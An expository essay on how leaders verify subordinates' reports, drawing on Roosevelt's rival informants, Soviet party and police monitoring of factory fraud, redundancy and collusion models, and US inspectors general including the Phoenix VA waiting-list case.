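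Ickes complained to the president that Hopkins wasted money on work of no lasting value, and Hopkins complained that Ickes took too long to hire anyone. Roosevelt therefore heard about the main weakness of each programme from the man with the strongest reason to point it out. Each man also had a reason to exaggerate, so Roosevelt could learn from the complaints where to look but not who was right.

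Roosevelt also had private informants. His wife Eleanor had learned to inspect state institutions for him when he was governor of New York. At first she told him what was on the menu, and he asked whether she had checked that the inmates were getting that food. After that she looked in the cooking pots. In 1941 he took on John Franklin Carter, a journalist and former State Department employee, to run a small intelligence unit. The wealthy yachtsman Vincent Astor ran another informal operation. According to the CIA's *John Franklin Carter's Career as FDR's Private Intelligence Operative*, Carter believed talented amateurs could outdo rigid bureaucrats.

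The political scientist Richard Neustadt wrote in *Presidential Power* (1960) that competition was the essence of how Roosevelt gathered information. A former aide told Neustadt that the president would ask him to look into a complicated matter, listen to what he had found after several days of work, and then show that he already knew it, along with something the aide had missed. Roosevelt rarely said where he had learned it. After this happened once or twice, the aide became very careful about his facts. The method probably deterred bad reports even when Roosevelt had no second source, because the aide could not tell whether he had one.

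### What the rivalry cost

Many of Roosevelt's officials saw only disorder. Henry Stimson, his secretary of war, wrote of the "inherently disorderly nature" of the administration. In *Roosevelt's use of information*, an interview with the historian David Reynolds, Laurence Rees notes that many people at the time thought the White House shambolic because only Roosevelt seemed to know what was going on. Reynolds replies that Roosevelt was paralysed from the waist down and could not move unaided. He could hardly visit offices to see for himself, so other people had to bring him information.

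Vague boundaries also took up officials' time. In the summer of 1941 Roosevelt made William Donovan responsible for coordinating intelligence, although the army, the navy and the FBI already collected it. The FBI was responsible for Latin America, and CIA's *Donovan's Original Marching Orders* describes how Donovan had to write to the president to deny that he had 90 representatives there, a story he called a "well-worn lie". For months, officials in Washington wanted to know exactly what his orders were, and twice in his first seven months the director of the Bureau of the Budget made a recommendation in response.

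A second source is also useless if the leader does not act on it. In the autumn of 1941 Carter sent a businessman, Curtis Munson, to find out whether people of Japanese descent on the West Coast were a danger. Munson reported that they were overwhelmingly loyal, and a naval intelligence officer, Kenneth Ringle, separately reached much the same view. Both men were right, but in his covering note Carter picked out some of Munson's more alarming passages. In February 1942 Roosevelt went against both men's findings and signed the order under which the army removed about 120,000 people from their homes.

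Nobody counted the false reports that Roosevelt's method exposed, so we cannot say how many there were. Much of the case for the method comes from sympathetic writers. Neustadt had worked for Roosevelt's successor, Harry Truman, and Greenstein points out that Neustadt's evidence had to come from only three presidents. Roosevelt himself had doubts. He appointed a committee on administrative management, which reported in 1937 that too many agencies answered to him and that he needed more staff. Some scholars still find the method attractive. A reviewer of Dickinson's later study recommended it as an alternative for anyone tired of calls for a highly structured executive branch.

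The method relied on an unusual leader. Schlesinger records that almost a hundred people could reach Roosevelt by telephone without telling a secretary what they wanted. Roosevelt also enjoyed gossip and remembered it. A leader who dislikes quarrels, or has no time to compare accounts, would get the disorder without much of the information.

### Overlap in Nazi Germany

Adolf Hitler's government had at least as many overlapping offices. In the mid-1930s the Foreign Office competed with a bureau under Joachim von Ribbentrop and a Nazi Party office under Alfred Rosenberg. In 1936 Hitler put Hermann Göring in charge of the Four-Year Plan, which overlapped with the work of the economics minister, Hjalmar Schacht, who resigned the next year.

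Historians disagree about whether Hitler intended this. Karl Dietrich Bracher argued that he deliberately set his subordinates against one another so that they would all need him to settle their disputes. Martin Broszat and Hans Mommsen thought the overlap developed largely unplanned under a ruler who avoided routine decisions, and Mommsen called Hitler a weak dictator in some respects. In Ian Kershaw's account, officials competed to guess what Hitler wanted and do it without waiting for orders.

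The overlap did not serve to inform Hitler on any of these accounts. If an official reported that one of Hitler's wishes was unworkable, his rivals could promise to carry it out. The SD, the SS security service, compiled secret reports on public opinion during the war, and some were frank, but there is little sign that Hitler read them. Joseph Goebbels and Martin Bormann attacked them as defeatist, the SD cut their circulation in 1943, and the reports ended in 1944.

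The difference is what a rival can gain by exposing a falsehood. Ickes could hope to gain money by showing that Hopkins was wasting it. Under Hitler, an official usually gained more by showing greater zeal. Soviet leaders faced a similar difficulty with the Party, the ministries and the police, which all reported on the same factories.

### When rivals reveal the truth

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) analyses when competition between people with something to gain brings out all the relevant facts. It assumes that the evidence is verifiable, so people can withhold a document but cannot forge one.

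Under some conditions the leader does not need a rival. Suppose a factory scores between 1 and 5 on a safety test, and its manager can either show the result or keep quiet. A manager with a 5 will show it. The leader can then assume that a silent manager has 4 or less, so a manager with a 4 does better by showing his result too. The same reasoning applies to managers with a 3 or a 2. A leader who treats silence as a score of 1 therefore learns the true score from the manager alone.

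But this leader has to know that the test exists and that the manager wants to look safe. If she doesn't, Milgrom and Roberts find that competition is not generally enough either. Competition does help if the rivals' interests are opposed enough that any mistake the leader makes hurts one of them, because that rival then has a reason to produce the missing document.

Rivalry alone does not guarantee such opposition. Ickes and Hopkins fought over how to divide the money for public works, but neither had much reason to tell Roosevelt that the country was spending too much on them. Two intelligence agencies may attack each other's sources while both exaggerate a threat that justifies their budgets. Before relying on rivals to answer a question, a leader should ask whether any of them would benefit from an unwelcome answer. If none would, she needs a source with no stake in the answer.

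### The price of silence

Rivals can also make secret deals with the people they check, as the engineer does with the worker in Tirole's model. In the 1986 version of that model, preventing such deals requires rewarding the checker for disclosure with at least as much as the checked party could pay for silence.

Suppose a contractor would lose $100,000 if anyone reported his faulty work. He would pay up to that amount for silence, so a single checker needs a reward of at least $100,000 for reporting him. If three bodies can each discover and report the fault, he has to bribe all three. A reward of $34,000 for each is then enough, because matching all three rewards would cost him $102,000. If he bribes them with favours, smaller rewards will often do, because favours are often worth less to the recipient than they cost the giver.

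The calculation fails if the three bodies answer to one official, because the contractor then needs to win over only that official. It also fails if the bodies trade favours. Two agencies that inspect each other can agree to ignore each other's faults without paying anything. Large rewards also encourage people to invent reports, as they would have for Xenophon's king, so the leader should pay only when someone else has confirmed the evidence.

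People can collude without being paid. Tirole cites the French sociologist Michel Crozier, who studied a Paris accounting agency and the state tobacco monopoly and found that foremen usually sided with their workers. Rivals who work side by side for years may develop similar loyalties. A leader should be suspicious when two bodies that used to criticize each other stop, especially if neither has changed how it works.

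### How much another checker adds

In *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), the political scientist Martin Landau defended duplication, which administrators have traditionally treated as waste. He borrowed from engineering the idea that a system can be more reliable than any of its parts. If a car has two independent brake circuits and each fails once in 100 emergencies, both will fail together once in 10,000. Landau argued that government offices can protect against one another's failures in the same way, provided that one office's failure does not cause another's.

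A simple formula shows how much depends on that condition. Let *q* be the chance that a checker working separately misses a fraud, and *n* the number of checkers. If they fail independently, all of them miss it with probability *q*ⁿ. Now let *c* be the chance that something makes them all fail together, such as a forged ledger on which they all rely. The fraud then survives with probability

*c* + (1 − *c*)*q*ⁿ

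The first term covers cases where all the checkers fail together, and the second covers the rest. With *q* = 0.3, the results are as follows.

| Number of checkers | Fraud survives if *c* = 0 | If *c* = 0.1 | If *c* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 percent | 37 percent | 44 percent |
| 2 | 9 percent | 18.1 percent | 27.2 percent |
| 3 | 2.7 percent | 12.4 percent | 22.2 percent |
| 4 | 0.8 percent | 10.7 percent | 20.6 percent |

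With three checkers and *c* = 0.2, a fraud is about eight times as likely to survive as it would be if the checkers failed independently. Adding a fourth checker lowers the chance of survival only from 22.2 to 20.6 percent, and no number of checkers can bring it below 20. Halving *c* with three checkers lowers it to 12.4 percent.

The columns are not perfectly comparable, because a shared failure also makes each checker worse on its own. But if each checker misses 30 percent of frauds in total, and shared failures account for 20 of those 30 points, three checkers together would still miss about 20 percent.

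A leader with money for a fourth checker should therefore usually spend it on making the existing three less alike. One could work from the accounts, another count the stock, and the third question customers. Checkers who use the same figures will all repeat any errors in them, and AI models that tend to make the same mistakes pose a similar problem. In the Gansu relief fraud, officials at every level shared the profits, so *c* was close to 1.

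Adding checkers also adds false alarms. If each wrongly flags 4 percent of true reports, three independent checkers will together flag 11.5 percent of them. In the earlier example of 950 true reports, they would wrongly flag about 109 instead of 38.

### When each checker relies on the others

The formula assumes that *q* stays the same when the leader adds a checker. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan (2004) warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that this could make the sites less secure. More guards mean a greater chance that one of them is working for the attackers. People may also take more risks because they feel safer, which Sagan called overcompensation, or make less effort because they expect others to do the work, which he called social shirking.

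In April 1994 two American fighter pilots shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. Each pilot was supposed to identify the helicopters independently. Carroll (2004), in *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle*, explains that the second pilot could not see clearly and said only that he saw two helicopters. Each pilot assumed that the other had identified them correctly.

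In Sagan's illustration of shirking, a single guard is 75 percent effective, and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Two guards who succeed or fail independently would stop 84 percent of attacks, but five would stop only 56 percent and six would stop none. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn 2004) shows that this result depends heavily on the assumptions. If each new guard instead makes the others 5 percent less effective than they were, total effectiveness rises to nearly 100 percent and stays there for any plausible number of guards. Adding guards may even make each one more willing to fight, because some guards at American plants had said they would probably run from a battle they expected to lose.

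Bunn notes that no public data show how strong these effects are. Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, simulated Sagan's three mechanisms and found support for two of them, but a simulation can show only that an argument is consistent. Bunn is right that the size of the effect matters more than whether it exists, and that a leader can partly measure it. He suggests mock attacks designed by people independent of the guards. Guards know when a mock attack is taking place, however, so they are likely to shirk less than usual, a problem that covert tests avoid.

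A leader with two reviewers can plant errors in the files they check, tell them half the time that a colleague will check the same file, and compare how many errors they catch. Suppose each catches 70 percent when working alone. If that rate holds when they expect a colleague, two independent reviewers will catch 91 percent between them. If it drops to 50 percent, they will catch only 75 percent, and the leader will be paying a second salary to catch five percentage points more than one reviewer would alone.

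Comparing which errors two reviewers catch can also show whether they work independently. If each independently catches 70 of 100 planted errors, they should both catch about 49 of the same errors, only one of them should catch about 42, and both should miss about nine. If they catch the same 70 and miss the same 30, they are probably copying each other or using the same source. In ordinary work, a leader may notice signs that the second reviewer is relying on the first, such as a second signature that always arrives within minutes of the first or a second report that repeats the first one's wording.

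Reviewers find it harder to rely on each other if each has to record a conclusion and the evidence for it before seeing anyone else's. If each of the two pilots had been required to name the type of helicopter before hearing the other's answer, the second would have had to admit that he could not tell.

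## Party, ministry and police reporting in the Soviet Union, and how local officials defeated it

At least six bodies monitored a Soviet factory in the 1930s, and each reported separately to Moscow. The ministry that ran the industry collected output figures, which the provincial Communist Party committee also followed. Party control officers investigated members who broke discipline, and state inspectors checked whether offices carried out government decisions. Prosecutors took offenders to court. The secret police, known as the NKVD from 1934 and the KGB from 1954, looked for sabotage and disloyalty.

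A factory director still had good reason to lie to all of them. Every enterprise had a plan, a compulsory production target, and falling one percentage point short of it in a month could cost the director a bonus worth 20 to 50 percent of his basic salary (Harrison 2010, *Forging Success*). Directors who fell short often reported goods that did not exist. The practice was so common that Russian had a word for it, *pripiski*, or "add-ons".

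A buyer waiting for the goods would notice at once, and several of the checkers should notice too. Whether they reported it depended largely on what their own superiors wanted from them.

| Body | What it had to show for its work | Likely bias in its reports |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry | Factories that met the plan | Hides shortfalls |
| Provincial party committee | Good harvests and industrial results | Hides shortfalls |
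| Party control | Investigations and expulsions | Finds too many offenders |
| State inspectors | Violations in state and economic offices | Finds too many violations |
| Prosecutors | Convictions, but also good relations with local party leaders | Spares people with connections |
| Secret police | Enemies uncovered | Invents enemies |

Markevich (2011), in *How Much Control is Enough?*, finds that Stalin several times kept the monitoring system small and encouraged whistleblowing to save money. The number of monitoring agencies grew anyway, partly because he could not count on the inspectors' loyalty. His orders never covered every case, so he also let inspectors intervene in the work they were checking.

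### Control commissions that local leaders controlled

The party set up control commissions in the early 1920s, at Lenin's suggestion, to investigate corruption, drunkenness and failure to carry out party decisions. Nobody could sit on both a control commission and a party committee. Getty (1997), in *Pragmatists and Puritans*, describes how local leaders got round this rule by having provincial organizations "elect" their own control commissions, which in practice let the party committee choose the members. By the late 1920s the commissions were mostly carrying out minor tasks for the committees.

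In 1933 the party commission for the Western Region, whose capital was Smolensk, and the matching state inspectorate handled more than 29,000 complaints. But party secretaries could steer the commissions towards their opponents and away from their friends, so a large caseload did not mean that a commission would investigate a secretary.

In a 1934 speech Stalin complained that provincial chiefs thought Moscow's decisions "were not written for them, but for fools". He blamed nine-tenths of the party's failures on the lack of proper checking. The party then created a Party Control Commission, which sent *plenipotentiaries*, or envoys with full powers, to the provinces. Moscow appointed the envoys, and they answered only to Moscow. They could attend any party meeting and give binding instructions to district committees. If provincial leaders refused to act, the envoys could appeal to the Central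 Committee, which directed the party between congresses.

The plenipotentiaries still had to work in provinces that local officials ran. When they met in June 1934, one complained that the party committee in his territory delayed or banned publication of his findings and wanted him to depend on it for buildings and resources. Another had criticized the Odessa committee at its own meeting, then came back from holiday to find that the minutes recorded neither his speech nor his presence. Some provincial committees argued that inspection stopped them from competing with provinces where inspectors interfered less. Their argument had some merit, because Moscow compared provinces largely by results that local officials reported.

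Lazar Kaganovich, who headed the new commission, tried to calm things down. He told the plenipotentiaries to keep party committees informed of their investigations and to publish nothing without the committees' approval.

They did better against smaller officials. In one district of the Stalingrad region, the party secretary had blocked complaints against his people, his deputy had quashed 43 indictments, and the courts had sold confiscated property to friends. The Control Commission expelled both men from the party, along with a third secretary and the judge. It also reinstated a railway conductor whose local committee had expelled him after he discredited one of its members.

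### Rumiantsev and Paparde

Ivan Rumiantsev had run the Western Region since 1929. He was an old revolutionary and a member of the Central Committee, and a district bore his name. Moscow judged him by the flax harvest, the collective farms and industrial output, and for years cared little how he achieved his results. He appointed capable people even when their class background or political past was suspect.

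Leonid Paparde arrived as plenipotentiary in 1935 and had to show that he was investigating and expelling people. Getty portrays him as a strict, suspicious man who saw class enemies everywhere.

That year Moscow ordered party committees to verify every member's documents. The Central Committee soon publicly criticized the Western Region for leaving the job to clerks, who had expelled innocent members in batches. Getty thinks the Control Commission probably prompted the criticism, because Paparde gave a speech full of examples from around the region two days later. The local newspaper, which Rumiantsev's committee controlled, took about two weeks to print the speech. The provincial leaders apologized and put much of the blame on the districts. In Saratov the first secretary, who led the provincial party, complained that the plenipotentiaries had become a second centre of power, and Moscow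 had to send a senior leader to overrule him.

The provincial secretaries won back most of what they had lost in March 1936. New rules required plenipotentiaries to tell first secretaries regularly what they planned to work on. When the commission's local sections received a complaint about a party leader, they often only had to make sure it reached the responsible party organization, which might be the one accused in the complaint. Nikolai Ezhov, by then head of the commission, told the plenipotentiaries that criticizing party committees was not their job. He also made them answerable for whether the provinces carried out Moscow's decisions. This was probably the most damaging change, because a checker who shares responsibility for a result has the same reason as the manager to hide a failure.

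Paparde and Rumiantsev clashed openly in March 1937 over an official named Reznikov. Paparde's office said it had compromising evidence against Reznikov and got the local prosecutor to approve his arrest. Rumiantsev called secret police headquarters in Moscow, which had no evidence against him, and the Smolensk police said they had none either. Paparde expelled Reznikov from the party anyway. This showed Paparde's independence, but he may have been wrong about Reznikov.

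Stalin then turned from checking the provincial leaders to arresting them. In June 1937 Kaganovich came to Smolensk and supervised the arrest of Rumiantsev and nearly all the region's other leaders. Paparde briefly became acting second secretary, but the police arrested him too in January 1938. At a 15-minute trial he confessed to belonging to a fascist organization, and the police shot him in August.

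By then the Control Commission had almost vanished from public view. In 1939 the party gave the commission's disciplinary work in the provinces to the provincial committees, so the new secretaries policed themselves, much as their predecessors had in the 1920s. Getty concludes that Stalin could not build a regular system of control and could govern as he wanted only by force. Getty's evidence comes mainly from Smolensk, which he considers close to the median province. His conclusion fits the commission's history, but the terror disrupted so many offices that nobody can tell how the 1936 rules would have worked in calmer years.

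### A tank factory two weeks behind

The commission survived, and its files help explain how false reports got past so many checkers. Harrison studied 59 trials from a campaign against false reporting in 1946 and 1947, and 88 cases that party investigators considered proven between 1943 and 1962. Former Soviet officials had told earlier researchers that small exaggerations were common and large ones rare. The detected frauds were large: where a figure was recorded, the false claim averaged 25 percent of the plan in the trials and 22 percent in the party cases.

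In August 1943 tank factory No. 255 in Cheliabinsk, in the Urals, reported that it had met its monthly plan, but it did not meet it until 15 September. On the last day of September it still had 44 percent of that month's plan to complete. The provincial party secretary knew this, but he told the director to make up the shortfall by 5 October instead of reporting it. On 2 October the factory reported 100.3 percent for September, a figure it did not reach until 15 October.

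The factory's own figures contained a clue, because they showed no output for the first half of October. Comparing several reports gives another clue. In the 16 party cases where Harrison found the percentage of the target that managers had falsely claimed, the lowest was 100 and the median was 100.9. A leader who sees many results just above target should look more closely. But this pattern does not prove fraud, since honest managers also stop near the target if beating it would raise next year's target.

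Some schemes needed the buyer's help. In November 1960 the farms of Ovruch, in Ukraine, could not deliver their quota of potatoes. Local leaders had the state purchasing office issue receipts for 2,000 tons that the farms were supposedly storing until spring, and the office paid 680,000 rubles for them. In spring the farms did not have the potatoes, so they "bought" them back for 1.4 million rubles. The farms lost 720,000 rubles and the industrial towns of eastern Ukraine went without the potatoes, but on paper the farms and the purchasing office had both met their plans.

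### How large a ring should be

Harrison expected investigators to catch mostly very small and very large rings. A director acting alone has nobody to back up his story, and in a very large ring somebody will probably talk. Medium-sized rings should escape more often and so appear less often in the files. By his count, 37 trials had one or two defendants, six had three to five, and five had six to 12. The gap is harder to see in the party cases, where 34 of 86 involved three to five people. There he relies on a statistical test, in which medium-sized rings are rarer than a standard curve predicts. He infers that a ring had an efficient size, large enough for its members to cover for one another and small enough to stay loyal.

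The evidence for this is weak. The trial counts add up to 48, but there were 59 trials, and the gap would disappear if the other 11 had three to five defendants. The number of defendants also depends on whom prosecutors were willing to charge, and Harrison notes that they rarely charged the higher officials who knew. The test may also fail only because it compares whole numbers of people with a smooth curve.

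A simple calculation shows why the reasoning is still useful. Suppose four people are well placed to notice a director's fraud: his accountant, his buyer, a ministry official and a party secretary. If he leaves them out, each has a 30 percent chance of reporting him within a year, so his chance of getting through the year is 0.7⁴, or 24 percent. If he brings in all four, and each has only a 5 percent chance of talking, his chance rises to 0.95⁴, or 81 percent. But if ten more people who would never have noticed the fraud join, each with the same 5 percent chance of talking, it falls to 49 percent. A leader who wants to break such a ring should add an observer who is well placed to notice fraud and hard to recruit.

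All these cases are frauds that somebody detected. The country had tens of thousands of enterprises, so 88 proven party cases in about 20 years must be a tiny part of the total. Justice ministries chose which trials to summarize, and nobody knows how the party selected its cases. A fifth of the population lived within 555 kilometres of Moscow, and that area accounted for about half of the party investigations but fewer than a tenth of the trials. Harrison suggests that managers near the capital had connections that kept them out of court. Moscow's investigators may also have found nearby factories easier to look into.

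### Why silence paid

Local officials often kept quiet because they were responsible for meeting the same target. A provincial secretary who exposed the tank factory would have been reporting a failure in his own province. In the earlier formula for several checkers, a shared target raises the chance that they all fail together.

Local officials also shared the guilt. A state farm director and the head of a tractor station told the plenipotentiary in Stalingrad that they were given building plans but no materials. Supply officials offered them nails and glass in return for meat, bread and money, so they broke the law in order to build. Another farm director sold 450 of the state's pigs. The Control Commission found that the district party committee, the local council and the prosecutor had all received pigs from the farm.

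Exposing a fraud brought little reward. Whistleblowers usually complained about colleagues or immediate superiors, who could retaliate long before Moscow replied. In 1947 a new law on theft of state property made it a crime not to report other people's crimes, which suggests that people were reluctant to inform.

The culprit would probably keep a similar job, since four out of five party investigations ended in a transfer or something milder. The penalties had no measurable relation to the size of the fraud. Good managers were scarce, and superiors often could not tell whether a manager had broken the rules for personal benefit or to get the job done. The courts were much harsher during the 1946–47 campaign, when each additional defendant added about a year to the ringleader's sentence, but there were almost no new cases by the following summer.

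### Why transfers did not break the family circles

Soviet leaders called these local alliances "family circles", and most Western scholars thought the leaders used frequent transfers to fight them. Oliver's *Turnover and "Family Circles" in Soviet Administration* puts the average tenure of a provincial first secretary at only about three or four years. In the city of Moscow, between 24 and 46 percent of top government posts changed hands in each two-year term from 1953 to 1965.

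Oliver notes that such rates do not show whether the circles broke up. An official loses his contacts if he moves from Smolensk to Saratov but keeps them if he moves to another office in Smolensk. Some officials below the first secretary spent most of their careers in one province, so a new first secretary had to work through people who already knew one another. Some scholars thought the leadership quietly tolerated the circles because the circles helped factories get scarce supplies.

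Moving managers frequently can even encourage fraud. Harrison describes managers who hoped to be gone before anyone noticed the missing goods, and some prosecutors dropped charges once an offender had moved on. A leader who rotates managers should have someone count the stock at each handover and hold the departing manager responsible for any shortage.

Leaving local leaders in place was no better. Estonia had the same party leader from 1950 to 1978, and Moldavia from 1961 to 1980. Leaders like these promoted their own people, according to Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Shakeup in the Republics*. In 1969 Moscow made Geidar Aliev, a career KGB officer, first secretary in Azerbaijan to break up such a network. He came from outside the party hierarchy, but he too had to show good results.

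### What gave the frauds away

People harmed by a fraud, or who had some other grievance, often exposed it. In October 1943 the minister congratulated the director of the tank factory on winning third prize in a national competition. The workers knew he had not earned it and began to grumble, and Harrison thinks their grumbling probably led to the fraud's exposure. In 1960 Cheliabinsk's city leaders certified 36 apartment blocks as finished although they lacked floors, plaster, water and heating, and some had no roof. The provincial party defended the officials, but the residents were so angry that the scandal became public.

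Managers who met their targets from secret reserves rarely got caught. In every case of this kind in the party files, an insider had complained about something else, such as corruption or nepotism. Some other frauds became too large to hide, as when Riazan province claimed huge meat deliveries and the meat never reached the shops.

The Control Commission largely missed the biggest wave of frauds, which peaked in 1960. In 1961 it admitted that it had received warnings about false farm reports but had neither put them together nor told the Central Committee. Unless someone reads and compares the reports from different channels, a leader may not learn of evidence that the organization already has.

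### What the secret police reported

The secret police had their own informers and could report to Moscow without going through provincial party leaders. Some of their reports were accurate but unwelcome. In early 1933 they described mass starvation and cannibalism in Ukraine. On 17 June 1941 the head of state security sent Stalin a warning that Germany was ready to attack, based on a source in the German air force headquarters. Stalin wrote on it that the source was spreading disinformation. Germany invaded five days later.

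These examples do not show how often the police corrected a false report from a factory or a province. The police could also side with local leaders. Getty found that in one district of the Western Region in 1937, they helped Rumiantsev's committee protect an unpopular party secretary from his own members, who voted him out anyway.

The police became far less reliable when Moscow demanded arrests. A secret order of July 1937 gave each province one quota of people to shoot and another to send to camps, and many local police chiefs asked for larger quotas. Interrogators tortured prisoners into naming accomplices, so one false confession produced more suspects, as had happened in the sorcery scare of 1768. The police shot about 680,000 people in 1937 and 1938. A separate body might have tested some of the confessions, but the Party Control Commission was in no position to do so, because from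 September 1936 Ezhov ran both the commission and the secret police.

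## Standing inspectors inside the organization: inspectors general in the United States

Inspectors general in the United States report both to the head of their department or agency and to Congress, whereas the Soviet Control Commission answered only to the party leadership. Each inspector general works inside the department or agency with a permanent staff of auditors and investigators. MeriTalk reports that there are more than 70 of these offices, with about 14,000 employees in total.

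### From the Continental Army to the 1978 Act

Before they had won their independence, Americans already disagreed about whom an inspector should report to. In December 1777 the Continental Congress made Thomas Conway inspector general of its army and had him report to its own Board of War instead of to George Washington, the commander in chief. Washington already distrusted Conway and kept him at a distance, and Conway resigned the next spring after inspecting little. His successor, the former Prussian officer Friedrich von Steuben, worked under Washington. He drilled the troops at Valley Forge and checked their numbers and equipment. Steuben achieved far more because Washington trusted him, but Congress could hardly have expected him to expose Washington's failings.

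Civilian departments relied for much longer on auditors who worked for the managers they audited. In 1962, after a fraud scandal, the secretary of agriculture created an inspector general by his own order, but a later secretary broke up the office in 1974. Congress then began creating such offices by law, starting with the Department of Health, Education and Welfare in 1976. The Inspector General Act of 1978 extended them to a dozen departments and agencies. Pasternak's *Undoing Accountability*, written for the advocacy group Public Citizen, describes the act as partly a response to the Watergate scandal.

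Congress has amended the Act several times, usually after someone found a way round it.

| Year | The problem | What Congress changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Many smaller agencies had no inspector general | About 30 more offices, with inspectors whom the agency heads appoint |
| 2008 | A president could remove an inspector before Congress heard of it | 30 days' notice to Congress, and a council to coordinate the inspectors |
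| 2016 | Agencies cited other laws to withhold records | Access to all agency records, unless a law expressly limits the inspector's access |
| 2022 | President Donald Trump had given vague reasons for removals in 2020 | Detailed, case-specific reasons for each removal, and limits on who can fill in |

### What an inspector can do

The president appoints about half of the inspectors, with the Senate's consent, and agency heads appoint the rest. The inspectors' auditors examine whether a programme follows the rules and spends its money sensibly, while their investigators pursue allegations against particular people. An inspector can demand the agency's records and subpoena documents from outsiders such as contractors, but most inspectors cannot force a former employee to testify. Inspectors can recommend changes to the agency but cannot order them, and they refer suspected crimes to prosecutors.

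The agency head has general supervision over the inspector but may not stop an audit, investigation or subpoena. The Act makes exceptions for a few departments, including Defense and Homeland Security. Their secretaries can halt an inquiry that involves certain sensitive matters, such as intelligence, but must explain the decision to Congress.

Twice a year the inspector gives the agency head a report on the office's work. The head has 30 days to send it to Congress and may add comments but not change the text. For a "particularly serious or flagrant" problem, the inspector writes to the head immediately, and the head must pass the letter to Congress within seven days. Inspectors rarely use this seven-day letter, perhaps because the threat of one is often enough. In October 2019 the acting inspector general of the Environmental Protection Agency used it to report that the agency's chief of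 staff would not fully answer investigators' questions. The agency's head forwarded the letter to Congress with his lawyers' rebuttal.

### What the double duty buys and costs

Because Congress will see the findings, an agency head cannot quietly suppress them and has a reason to fix a problem before the hearings start. Reporting to Congress also helps when the agency head is the one hiding something. Private envoys such as Montgomery's liaison officers cannot help in that case, because they report only to the person at fault.

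Inspectors' reports to Congress discourage candour within the agency. A secretary who wonders whether a favourite programme is failing might like to find out privately, but an inspector's answer may reach the secretary's opponents in Congress. Managers know this too, and may give auditors only the documents they ask for. Leaders who want frank early warnings will therefore still need a second, private channel. Members of Congress also have their own interests, and may pay more attention to a small scandal than to a dull report about a large loss.

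In 1977 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel objected to the bill, advising that executive branch officials could not owe obligations to both the president and Congress without violating the separation of powers. President Jimmy Carter still signed the Act in 1978.

### The waiting list in Phoenix

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for former soldiers, wanted new patients to see a doctor within 14 days. Hospitals reported their own waiting times, and managers' bonuses and pay rises depended partly on the results. In October 2013 Sam Foote, a doctor at the VA hospital in Phoenix, Arizona, complained to the department's inspector general that the hospital was hiding long waits. Because he thought the inquiry was moving too slowly, he also went to a House committee and the press. By late April 2014 the story was national news.

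The inspector's staff drew a random sample of 226 first appointments from the 2013 fiscal year and worked out how long each patient had waited from the underlying records rather than the hospital's summary figures.

| | Hospital's reported figures | Inspector's findings |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait | 24 days | 115 days |
| Patients who waited more than 14 days | 43 percent | 84 percent |

With 226 cases, the margin of error on the 84 percent is about five points either way, so chance cannot explain the gap. The staff also found about 1,700 veterans who were waiting for an appointment but were not on the official waiting list. One common trick was to offer a patient the first available appointment and record that date as the one the patient had wanted, which reduced the reported wait to almost nothing.

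The inspector published these findings on 28 May 2014. Two days later Eric Shinseki, the secretary of veterans affairs, resigned. He said he had been "too trusting" and had accepted misleading reports about waiting times as accurate.

The final report came in August, with 24 recommendations that the department accepted. In it, the inspectors wrote that they could not conclusively confirm Foote's allegation that delays had caused deaths. That sentence was not in the draft the department had received for comment, and some members of Congress suspected that officials had asked for it. The acting inspector general said that his own office had added it. Showing managers a draft lets them correct mistakes, but the inspector should keep every version and record who requested each change.

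The inquiry proved the false reporting, but it came late. The same office had issued 18 reports since 2005 on faulty scheduling and long waits at VA hospitals. After nine years of these warnings to the department, its secretary still believed the hospitals' figures.

### What "potential savings" means

Inspectors general usually describe their value in dollars. The *Annual Report to the President and Congress* from CIGIE, the inspectors' council that Congress created in 2008, claims about $65.6 billion in potential savings for the 2025 fiscal year, or about $17 for every dollar spent on the offices. MeriTalk reported the previous year's total, $71.1 billion, as money the inspectors had "saved".

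Most of it is money that agencies could save if they followed the advice. Pasternak divides the 2025 total into $45 billion from audit recommendations and $20.6 billion from investigations. The audit figure includes *questioned costs* (payments that auditors think broke a rule or lacked proper records) and *funds put to better use* (money the agency could spend more efficiently). Suppose auditors find $10 million of payments without receipts. The agency later finds receipts for $8 million, demands the other $2 million back and recovers half of it. The inspector's total for the year still includes the full $10 million, although the government got back only $1 million.

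The money from investigations is more certain, but it includes fines and settlements that people owe and may never pay. It is also hard to tell how much of it to credit to inspectors general. *Report Outlines Contributions of Inspectors General Fired by Trump* (Cornett, 2025) mentions a $950 million judgment against the defence contractor Raytheon in a case where the Defense Department's inspector general had a role, but prosecutors might have brought some such cases without an inspector.

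Even so, the offices probably pay for themselves. If $65.6 billion is a return of 17 to one, they cost about $3.9 billion. They would cover that cost if only six percent of the $65.6 billion were real money that the government would otherwise have lost. Investigations alone brought in about $5 for each dollar the offices cost, at least on paper.

People misuse these totals in political arguments. Cornett describes a report by Senate Democrats that compared $175 billion in potential savings, from the offices whose inspectors Trump fired in early 2025, with the $150 billion that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting office, then projected. Neither figure was money already saved, and DOGE's list of savings had at one point recorded an $8 million contract as $8 billion.

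The share of recommendations that agencies carry out is a more useful measure. The Government Accountability Office reports that agencies have implemented about 77 percent of its recommendations on duplication and cost savings since 2011, according to FedScoop. The record of inspectors general is harder to sum up, because each office tracks its own recommendations and decides when an agency has done enough. In 2013 a House committee counted nearly 17,000 open recommendations from inspectors general, with potential savings of $67 billion. Some were recent or disputed, so the count is not a failure rate. A leader can judge one office by checking a random sample of its three-year-old recommendations that are marked as finished, to see whether the agency's practice changed.

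Dollar totals also reward the wrong work if a leader mainly wants to know whether reports are true. The Phoenix inquiry exposed one of the worst cases of false reporting in the government, but reviewing its central sample recovered no money.

### The dismissals of 2025

The Act has always let the president remove an inspector for any reason, though he must tell Congress 30 days beforehand and explain why. Ronald Reagan dismissed all the inspectors he could on his first day in 1981, then reappointed five of them after protests from both parties. Barack Obama and Joe Biden each removed one over alleged misconduct.

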